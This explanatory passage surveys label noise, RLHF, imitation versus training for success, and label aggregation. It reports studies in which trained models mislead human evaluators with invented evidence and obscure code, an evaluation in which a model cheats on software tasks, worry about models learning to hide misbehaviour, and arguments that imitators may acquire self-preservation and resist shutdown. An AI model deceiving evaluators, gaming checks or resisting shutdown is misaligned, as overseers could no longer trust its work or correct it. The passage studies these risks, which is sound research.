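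People may also fail to notice that a recorded choice isn't theirs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two replies and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91 per cent of these 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected reply. This is evidence against relying on labellers' explanations to verify their labels. It is weaker evidence that their original choices were arbitrary, since the page didn't show both replies and a person can forget a choice that was sound when they made it.

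Wu also trained reward models after reversing some labels at random. With 10 per cent reversed, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by less than one percentage point, too little for most engineers to notice. Reversing 30 per cent of the labels did far more damage when they were labels for the closest comparisons than when they were for the clearest. With half reversed, the labels carried no information, and picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 replies was no better than picking at random. Yet the reward model's score for the chosen reply kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so an engineer who watched only that score would have thought the replies were steadily improving.

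Estimates of the overall error rate vary too widely to be of much use. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, software based on confident learning, on several datasets, and it flagged 3.6 per cent of labels in HelpSteer, 39 per cent in HH-RLHF and 48 per cent in SHP. In older datasets, only about half of such flags marked real errors. With two possible labels, a figure near 50 per cent could also mean that the software's model couldn't predict people's choices. Pan and colleagues tested their remedy on labels they had reversed artificially, and the experiments with tweets showed that such errors can be much easier to overcome than human mistakes.

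All these studies measure labellers' behaviour. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) conjecture that one cause may be sustained stress, which could lead labellers to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation. If many labellers work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together, and averaging their labels would not remove the shift. Content moderators are known to suffer such stress, but nobody has shown that it changes preference labels.

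A small shared shift could still matter, as their illustrative figures show. If stress affects a fifth of the labels and, in those labels, raises the chance of preferring a certain kind of reply by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for it rises from 50 to 53 per cent, which creates a reward gap of 0.12. At β = 10, a model that began by giving such replies half the time would end up giving them 77 per cent of the time.

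### Answers that labellers can't check

Labellers can be consistent and attentive and still reward the wrong behaviour, because they can judge only what they see. OpenAI's 2017 presentation of the backflip research described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and labellers watching the video approved. Because the researchers knew that the labellers were misjudging depth, they were able to fix the problem by adding lines to the scene, which let people see that the hand wasn't holding the ball.

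When labellers judge written answers, the evidence they lack may be a passage they have no time to read or a test that nobody has run. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In QuALITY, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In APPS, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and experienced programmers had ten minutes to read and test it. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count how often people accepted a wrong one.

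The researchers trained the QuALITY model on two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For APPS they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

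| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Accepted after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The rises are in percentage points, although Wen and colleagues write them as percentages in their summary. Relative to the starting rates, people accepted wrong outputs about 60 per cent more often in the first and last cases. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but approval rose by between 6 and 14 points. In the first case, evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

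The trained QuALITY model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its errors. The trained APPS model wrote tangled programs that were hard to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of these tests, although the model had never seen them. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those it wrote before training, so laziness doesn't explain their errors.

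The researchers also trained models on the true answers. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. In the APPS result, a program gamed an automatic check, a problem the next section covers, but the check stood in for human judgement and the result also fooled people. The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators had limited time. People with more time would catch more errors, but a company that collects millions of labels can't have experts spend hours on each one.

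### Reporting what a human would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published in 2021 by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, describes an extreme case of this problem. A hypothetical AI system guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show. A thief might replace the diamond and fix a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look normal, but the system might have worked out what had happened in order to predict it. The researchers want to train a second component, the reporter, to use the system's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

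People can label cases they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those labels. A direct translator reports what the system's information implies about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people are right, so the labels can't distinguish them. The owner most needs the truth when the thief fools the camera, and in that case the two reporters give different answers.

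If some labels are wrong, training favours the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and the thief fools them in ten. The direct translator matches 990 labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000. Removing the ten mistakes would only make the two match the labels equally well, and the result of training would then depend on which was easier to learn.

The argument assumes that the system has information people lack, that it can predict their mistakes, and that training can find a human simulator at least as easily as a direct translator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't claim that this will always happen. They want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe one plausible situation where it fails. For instance, they consider penalising complicated or slow reporters, because simulating a person should take more work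 than reading off an answer. But they argue that translation could be even harder if the system's concepts are very different from ours.

One response is that the worst case may be unlikely. If a system's concepts resemble human ones, "the diamond is there" may be simple to read from its internal information, while a full model of a person's reasoning and mistakes would be harder to learn. The weak-to-strong experiments give this some support, though the students copied some of their supervisors' errors. Another response is to give labellers better evidence, such as the lines in the robot's scene, or AI tools that help them check. This reduces the number of cases that fool people, but someone still has to know whether the remaining labels are right.

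The experiments by Wen and colleagues are only partial evidence for the argument, because a model can produce a persuasive wrong answer without representing the right one internally. The researchers tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, using a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The method did little better than chance on their own model, either because it missed the information or because the model didn't have it.

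## Is it better to train for success than for imitation?

Training for success produces stronger systems than imitation does when a program can check success correctly and with little computation, as in Go and much of mathematics. When the check is flawed, the system gets better at passing it, which may not help the people who use the system. Researchers disagree about which aim is safer, and developers of language models usually combine the two.

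### Two ways to learn Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind built its first champion-level Go programs by training a network to predict human experts' moves and then improving it through self-play (games against itself). Its 2017 program AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design trained on human moves.

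AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability *p*(*a*) for each move *a*, along with a forecast *v* of the result. It started with random settings, so its first games were random too. Before each move, a search program explored 1,600 lines of play, guided by the network, and recorded the share π(*a*) that began with each move. The search usually favoured stronger moves than the network did alone. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

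(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

where *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. (A further small term kept the network's weights from growing too large.) The second part of the formula is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary supervised learning. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned partly by imitation, but it imitated its own search, and each improvement in the network made the next search stronger.

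The researchers measured how often each network's most probable move was the one a professional had played.

| Network | Training | Agreement with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, human moves | 3 days | 54.3% |
| Smaller network, self-play | 3 days | 49.0% |
| Larger network, self-play | 40 days | 51.3% |

The network trained on human moves predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play program did, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Grading the two by their agreement with professionals would therefore have favored the weaker player. After 72 hours, the self-play program won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. It also came to prefer some corner sequences that professionals had not known.

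The comparison was somewhat unfair to imitation, because the human training games came from amateurs. AlphaGo Master is a better test of whether human games help, because it learned from them first and then used nearly the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero. Master reached a rating of 4,858, against 5,185 for the larger version of Zero, and lost their match 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-designed features, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, but it shows that the stronger program didn't need human games.

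Go is unusually well suited to this kind of training. The rules determine exactly who won each finished game, a computer can play millions of games in a few days, and winning is what players want. The boat-racing game in which an agent went round in circles also had an exact score and allowed unlimited practice, but its score did not measure what players wanted.

### Language models with checkable answers

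The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero applied the same idea to language. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a program rewarded the model for correct final answers to mathematics problems, for code that passed a set of tests, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The reward did not favour any particular way of reasoning. DeepSeek suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, partly because people usually leave their checks and second thoughts out of written solutions.

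The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training scored each answer against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get 1 point each, while the rest get 0, ignoring the reward for format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

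On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers also grew longer and more often included checks and alternative approaches.

DeepSeek next trained the original model on several thousand readable solutions to produce R1-Dev1. DeepSeek then alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning to produce the final R1. The table gives their scores as percentages.

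| Test | R1-Zero | R1-Dev1 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred replies) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Dev1 was worse than R1-Zero at mathematics and science but much better at following instructions. DeepSeek attributes the lower scores to the small number of examples, so those scores are weak evidence against imitation in general. Those few thousand examples also raised the AIME score far above the original 15.6 per cent. But most of the imitated reasoning came from R1-Zero, so R1-Dev1 was largely copying a system that DeepSeek had trained for success.

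R1-Zero depended on imitation too. It started from a model that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, much of it mathematics and code. DeepSeek suggests that this training let the model write plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. A network that started with random settings, as AlphaGo Zero's did, would almost never write a correct solution, so it would have little to learn from.

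Measurements in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, help to separate selection from new ability. Reinforcement learning raised one model's success rate on office-type tasks from 73.3 to 89.3 per cent when it had a single attempt. Before this training, the model could already solve 90.7 per cent of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts, so most of the improvement came from doing reliably what it could already do occasionally. But that share also rose to 98.1 per cent after training, which selection among its earlier answers can't easily explain.

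Verifiable rewards cover only part of what people want from a language model. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness is hard to determine, and the company had no reliable way to check the quality of writing. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the model judges answers against a written list of criteria, and training improves both its judging and its answers. This requires only a small number of human labels.

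DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but they come from a model that learned its standards from people, so they are not verifiable rewards. DeepSeek warned in its 2025 report that such scores become easier to exploit as training goes on. It therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

### When an imitator leaves the demonstrators' path

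Imitation can fail even when every label is correct. As with Pomerleau's van, a small mistake can put an imitator in a situation that no demonstrator faced, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this could get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task has *T* steps, each wrong step costs at most 1, and the imitator departs from the demonstrator with probability ε at each step in the situations the demonstrator visits. In the worst case, the imitator never recovers from its first mistake, so a first mistake at step *t* costs *T* − *t* + 1. The expected cost is then at most

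ε × [*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2,

which is never more than ε*T*². An X-ray program's mistakes would cost only ε*T* over *T* films, because misreading one film doesn't change the next.

Suppose an imitator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an error at each step and never recovers from one. On average, it gets about 0.5 steps wrong in a task of 100 steps and about 48 in a task of 1,000 steps. The task is ten times as long, but the expected number of wrong steps is almost a hundred times as high. In many real tasks, errors do less damage because recovery is possible, as when a driver who drifts a little steers back.

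In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first train the system on demonstrations, then let it act. An expert labels each situation the system got into with the right action. The engineers add these labels to the data, retrain the system and repeat. This teaches the system to recover from its own mistakes. Its expected loss grows roughly as *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover quickly, *u* is small and the loss grows in proportion to the task's length.

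In a racing game used to test DAgger, a program trained by ordinary imitation kept driving off the track however many laps a person demonstrated. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds. The method is harder to use with a real car, because a half-trained system has to drive it and the expert has to say how to steer without feeling the car respond.

A language model has the same problem, since every word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a remedy that uses the same idea as DAgger. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models, for fields such as mathematics and programming, using demonstrations and then reinforcement learning. A single student model then writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards those of the relevant specialist. The specialists can label every word the student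 writes, which would be far too much work for human experts. The last stage of training is imitation again, but of models that were trained for success.

Recent theory has revised Ross and Bagnell's conclusion. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra begin *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) from what an imitator can lose over a whole task. When the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected loss is at most about

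(range of possible total scores) × (probability that the imitator ever departs from the demonstrator).

Ross and Bagnell's assumptions allow each factor to grow with *T*, which gives ε*T*². But a longer demonstration also contains more labels. Foster and colleagues show that if the imitator applies the same rule at every step and can learn the demonstrator's rule, the second factor depends on the number of complete demonstrations and the complexity of the rule, but not on *T*. In a task that ends in success or failure, the first factor doesn't grow with *T* either. Under these conditions, DAgger has no general advantage over plain imitation.

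The result is less helpful for robots, whose actions are quantities such as a steering angle. A robot never matches a demonstrated angle exactly, so it always departs somewhat from the demonstrator. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie prove that the errors of simple imitators can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the robot's surroundings tend to damp small disturbances. Compounding error is therefore a stronger objection to imitation in robotics than in writing, although human writers don't meet the condition of always doing the same thing in the same situation.

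### Automatic checks are proxies too

A verifiable reward replaces the labeller's opinion with a check, but somebody still has to write that check. Tests run a program only on particular inputs, so a program that fails on other inputs can still pass. A check of the final answer accepts the right number even if the reasoning was wrong.

Training on a flawed check increases correct answers and wrong answers that pass in the same proportion. Suppose a model writes a correct program on 10 per cent of its attempts at a problem, a wrong one that passes the tests on 2 per cent, and a failing one on the rest. If training eliminates the failures and keeps the ratio between the other two kinds the same, 83 per cent of the programs will be correct and 17 per cent will be wrong but pass. On a harder problem, where only 0.1 per cent of the first attempts are correct and 2 per cent are wrong but pass,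 about 95 per cent of the programs will be wrong after training, though all will pass. A flawed check therefore does the most damage on problems that the model can rarely solve.

Good tests take work to build. For several thousand competition problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had a language model write candidate tests. DeepSeek then discarded tests that correct programs failed, and kept sets of tests that caught the flaws in known incorrect programs. The remaining tests are good at catching mistakes that programmers have already made, but a model in training may make different ones.

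Even when a model doesn't cheat, the score it is trained to raise can overstate its progress on the tasks themselves. For the office-work model in *K2-Horizon*, the score after deductions for faults such as badly formed commands rose by 21.3 points, from 58.9 to 80.2. Before those deductions, the score rose by only 11 points, from 69.3 to 80.3. About half of the gain therefore came from committing fewer faults, which is a real improvement, rather than from completing more tasks.

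The effect of cheating on measurement can be much larger. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

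| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other evidence, it believed the model was not far beyond its rivals.

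METR tested a finished model and did not trace the cheating to its training. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation therefore shows that a capable model will exploit an automatic check, but not that training on such checks taught it to. But if a developer trained a model on tasks like these and failed to detect the cheating, the training would reward the cheating as success.

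Developers can penalise the cheating they detect, but this could leave behind the kinds they can't detect. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Would an imitator be safer?

An advantage of imitation is that it keeps a system's behaviour within the human range. A perfect imitator takes an action only as often as people would in the same situation. If almost nobody would disable a safety system to finish a task sooner, the imitator would almost never do so either. A system trained for success will disable it whenever that raises its score, unless the score counts the harm. People can't write down everything they want a system to avoid, but a system that copies their behaviour can follow many of the restrictions they leave out.

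Real imitators are imperfect, and one mistake can lead to events that no demonstrator would have caused. In 2021, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda released *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which describes a cautious imitator designed to limit this risk. The imitator considers several models of the demonstrator that fit the behaviour so far, and gives each action the lowest probability any leading model gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do. If three models of a driver put the chance of braking at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the chance of swerving at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the imitator brakes with probability 0.7, swerves with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.2.

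Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in control, it remains unlikely with the imitator in control. This applies to any such event, so nobody has to list the dangers in advance. The imitator also asks the demonstrator for help less and less often. But one of the imitator's candidate models must describe the demonstrator correctly, the demonstrator must be available to answer, and the general method needs far too much computation to run. Developers of current language models use neither this method nor any other with a comparable guarantee.

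Other researchers doubt that humanlike behavior is safe in a machine. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that a system trained to imitate people may acquire human aims such as self-preservation. Russell, the textbook's co-author, has similarly argued in talks and interviews that people write to persuade, sell things or gain influence, and that a system that predicts their writing well may come to pursue the same ends. He distinguishes knowing about a human aim from adopting it. A household robot should learn that its owner wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

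According to this objection, an imitator does behave like a person, but that isn't enough. People normally resist being killed, but a program that resisted being switched off in the same way would be dangerous, particularly if it ran in thousands of copies. This is only a possible result of imitation, because a model can predict a murderer's next line in a novel without adopting the murderer's aims. Researchers don't yet know how to tell reliably which aims, if any, a model has adopted. Training for success doesn't avoid the problem either, because a system can't finish its task if it is switched off, so almost any objective gives it some reason to stay on.

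Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disputes that imitation keeps a system's abilities within human limits. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "8633 = 89 × 97" chose the two primes and multiplied them. A model given "8633 =" has to find the factors to predict what comes next, and with large enough primes no person could do this. Similarly, someone can write down the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a model has to predict the result from the description of the experiment.

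Training therefore rewards abilities beyond those of the writers, but a model may not acquire them, and Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect language models to learn to factorise very large numbers. Chess models that beat the players they learned from had already shown that imitators can exceed their sources in a more ordinary way. His argument is weaker against the claim that imitation limits behaviour, because a perfect predictor asked to write freely would still write what people write. The extra ability would matter more if developers later trained the same model for success, as they usually do.

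### The penalty for departing from an imitative model

Developers often combine the two aims through the penalty that RLHF places on departures from a model's earlier behaviour. DeepSeek used the same kind of penalty with verifiable rewards. If the earlier version is called the reference model, training maximises

average reward − *c* × average of log(*p*_new / *p*_reference).

Here *p*_new and *p*_reference are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to an answer, and the averages are over the new model's answers. The coefficient *c* is 1/β in the earlier RLHF notation. InstructGPT's reference model had learned from contractors' demonstrations, so the penalty measured how far the new model departed from a model trained to imitate people.

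The penalty rules out any answer to which the reference model assigns a probability of zero, because giving that answer would make the penalty infinite. If the reference model assigns an answer a probability of *p* above zero, the penalty for always giving that answer is *c* × ln(1/*p*). The logarithm is about 2.3 for a probability of one in ten and 13.8 for one in a million, so the penalty is only six times as large for an answer that is 100,000 times rarer.

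The size of the penalty depends on how unusual an answer is, not on whether it is harmful. If the reference model flatters users in a tenth of its replies, a model that flatters them in every reply receives only a small penalty. A correct proof that people would hardly ever think of receives a larger one. A strong penalty of this kind would have made AlphaGo Zero less likely to play corner sequences that professionals didn't know.

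A weak penalty leaves a lot of room for change. DeepSeek set *c* to 0.001 for R1-Zero. In the formula above, the penalty for always giving a one-in-a-million answer would be about 0.014, against a reward of 1 for passing the check. (The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek's algorithm rescales rewards and applies the penalty word by word.) DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400 steps. If the odds of some behaviour doubled in each of these 26 periods, they would be about 67 million times higher by the end, although the model never moved far from its current reference. A penalty used this way slows each change but does not keep the model close to human behaviour. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that replacing the reference was meant to balance stability against the freedom to explore.

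Keeping the original imitator as the reference doesn't fully solve the problem. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) studies a reference model that learns from a trusted person's behaviour and stays uncertain about what that person would do in new situations. It therefore gives some probability to many simple patterns of behaviour that the person would never show. A system seeking reward can create a new situation and follow one of these patterns. The first few strange actions carry a penalty, but the reference model then predicts that the pattern will continue, so later ones carry almost no penalty.

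The four researchers prove this for idealised systems. They also found some evidence of the effect when they trained a real language model, though they say current systems are too weak to show it exactly as their theory describes. They propose using the cautious imitator as the reference model instead. It gives very little probability to an action if that action is unlikely under any of its leading models of the person, and when those models disagree, it asks the person what to do.

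## Can labels be treated as evidence instead of being copied?

Engineers can treat labels as evidence by modelling how labellers make mistakes and using that model to infer the correct answers. The result depends on the model, and labels alone are often not enough to check whether it is right.

### Estimating the answers and the error rates together

A hospital could work out how much to trust each label if it knew its radiologists' error rates, and it could calculate those rates if it knew the right answers, but it usually knows neither. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate both together, using patient records as their example.

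Suppose three radiologists, A, B and C, each label the same 100 films.

| A | B | C | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| fracture | fracture | fracture | 14 |
| clear | fracture | fracture | 6 |
| clear | fracture | clear | 15 |
| clear | clear | fracture | 15 |
| clear | clear | clear | 50 |

The method starts from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, which gives 20 fractures. It then compares each radiologist with those answers. Radiologist A missed 6 of the 20 fractures, or 30 per cent. B and C missed none, but each reported a fracture on 15 of the 80 clear films, or about 19 per cent.

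Next, the method uses these rates to reconsider the answers. The probability that a film's true answer is *k* is proportional to

π(*k*) × θ_A(A's label | *k*) × θ_B(B's label | *k*) × θ_C(C's label | *k*),

where π(*k*) is the share of films whose answer is *k*, and each θ is how often that radiologist gives that label when *k* is true. For the six films on which only A wrote "clear", this product is 0.2 × 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.06 for a fracture and 0.8 × 1 × 0.1875 × 0.1875 = 0.028 for an intact bone. The probability of a fracture is therefore 0.06/0.088 = 0.68. The method now counts each of these films as 0.68 of a fracture, recalculates the error rates, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

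| Round | Probability of a fracture on the six films | Fractures A misses | False alarms by B and by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 30% | 19% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 23% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 19% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 16% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11% | 23% |
| Final | 0.25 | 10% | 23% |

The procedure, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure", eventually reverses the majority's verdict on the six films because B and C should sometimes raise false alarms on the same film by chance. Each has a false-alarm rate of 23 per cent, so this should happen on about 4.5 of the 84.5 films that the method estimates are clear, leaving 1.5 of the six as likely fractures.

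An early application was *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), which Skene co-authored. Ten anaesthetists judged from records whether 200 patients were fit for surgery, and the researchers placed each anaesthetist on a scale from optimist to pessimist.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), applied the method to crowd workers' judgements of which meaning a word had in a sentence. They point out that a biased labeller can still be informative. If enough other labellers are reliable, someone who always answers yes-or-no questions wrongly is as informative as someone who always answers them correctly. But a labeller who writes "fracture" on nine X-rays in ten, whether or not the bone is broken, has no effect on the estimated answers.

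### Mistakes that leave no trace in the labels

The method assumes that, for any given true answer, labellers err independently. Suppose five of the 50 films that all three radiologists called clear actually show subtle fractures. The table of labels would be the same, so the method would still treat all 50 bones as intact and estimate that B and C never miss a fracture. Adding more radiologists who miss the same fractures would only strengthen the apparent evidence that the bones are intact.

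Reversing every answer and assuming that all three radiologists are usually wrong would explain the labels equally well. The method avoids this explanation only because it starts from the majority vote.

To find shared mistakes, the hospital needs some independently checked answers, such as the outcome labels discussed earlier. It could order better scans for a random 20 of the 50 films that everyone called clear. If two showed fractures, the best estimate would be that five of the 50 do. With so few scans, though, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 13. Checking only the disputed films would miss these fractures. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites earlier research showing that even a few checked answers can greatly improve estimates of labellers' quality.

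Independence is an especially doubtful assumption when language models supply the labels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 sentence pairs, counting the majority answer of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

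*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ),

where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right on 72 per cent of pairs, but nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Across all Kohli's datasets, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11 per cent of this kind of gap, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers. Some of the models' "errors" may have been defensible readings that most people didn't share.

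A better model of how judges' labels depend on one another can help. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes an extreme case where each judge says "yes" half the time, whatever the truth, but the judges mostly agree when the truth is "yes" and not when it is "no". A single label therefore carries no information about the truth, but with enough judges the amount of agreement reveals the answer. A method that assumes independence can't use the agreement, so it never does better than guessing the more common answer.

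Another approach is to ask labellers for more than a label. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) describes a method by Prelec and colleagues that also asks people to predict how others will answer, then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose 65 per cent of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 35 per cent say it isn't, but on average people expect only 15 per cent to say it isn't. The method picks "it isn't", which is right because the capital is Harrisburg. It works because people who know the right answer often also know the common mistake, so it doesn't help when nobody knows the answer.

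### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

Everything so far assumes that each question has a true answer. In 2020 Dorottya Demszky and colleagues released GoEmotions, a dataset of about 58,000 Reddit comments. Three people marked each comment with any of 27 emotions or as neutral, and two more did the same if the first three disagreed completely. At least three people chose the same label on only 31 per cent of comments. For training, the researchers kept a label only if at least two people had chosen it, which removed about 6 per cent of the comments and many answers from the rest.

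The rule discards any label that only one person gave, whether it was a slip or came from the only person who noticed that the comment was sarcastic. It also keeps mistakes that two people share. All the labellers were English speakers from India, while much of Reddit's slang is American. In 2022 Surge AI rechecked 1,000 of the comments and judged about 30 per cent of them mislabelled, partly because the labellers had missed American idioms. Surge AI sells labelling, so it had a commercial interest in that finding, but adding more labellers from the same group would not have shown whether it was right, because they might have missed the same idioms.

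Barbara Plank, a researcher in language technology, made the general case against such rules in a 2022 paper on what she called human label variation. She argued that labellers often disagree because an item has several plausible answers, and that researchers should publish every labeller's answers and account for the variation when they train and test systems.

One way to treat labels as evidence is to train on the full spread of people's answers. If 70 per cent of people call a blurred picture a cat and 30 per cent call it a dog, a network trained on the spread learns to give "cat" a probability of about 0.7. Training on the majority label would push that probability towards 1. Joshua Peterson and colleagues tested this in 2019, using about 50 people's answers for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks trained on the spread did better on pictures from other collections and were harder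 to fool with deliberately altered pictures. Nearly all these photographs have a right answer, so the spread mostly showed which ones were hard to recognise. The result is therefore weaker evidence about questions of taste or morality.

Test questions have the same problem. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 questions from each of ten tests of AI systems, on subjects such as irony, social situations and moral permissibility. They asked 240 people to rate each possible answer on a scale from 1 to 100. On average, 63.5 per cent of participants agreed with a question's official answer, and on 26.7 per cent of questions fewer than half did. More than half the ratings were between 20 and 80, so people were often unsure as well as divided.

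Ying and colleagues conclude that a test of how humanlike a system is should have an answer key that comes from people and includes their disagreements. That follows for a test of acting humanly, but low agreement doesn't show that an official answer is false. In one of the ten tests, participants judge whether two lines of film dialogue come from the same character, and the correct answer depends on the script, no matter how many of them guess wrong.

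Engineers therefore have to choose how much of the disagreement to keep.

| What the system learns | When it is suitable | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| One majority label | The question has one right answer and labellers make different mistakes | It discards minority readings and keeps shared mistakes |
| The spread of labels | People differ, and users need to know by how much | It mixes mistakes with reasonable readings and depends on who did the labelling |
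| A separate model of each labeller | People differ from one another but are consistent themselves | It needs many labels per person, and somebody must decide whose answer counts |

Jury learning, introduced by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues in 2022, makes the last of these decisions explicit. A model predicts how each labeller would judge a comment, and the website's owner chooses the make-up of a jury whose predicted verdict decides what happens to the comment. The method includes no test of which jury is fair. When moderators chose their own juries, 14 per cent of the verdicts changed.

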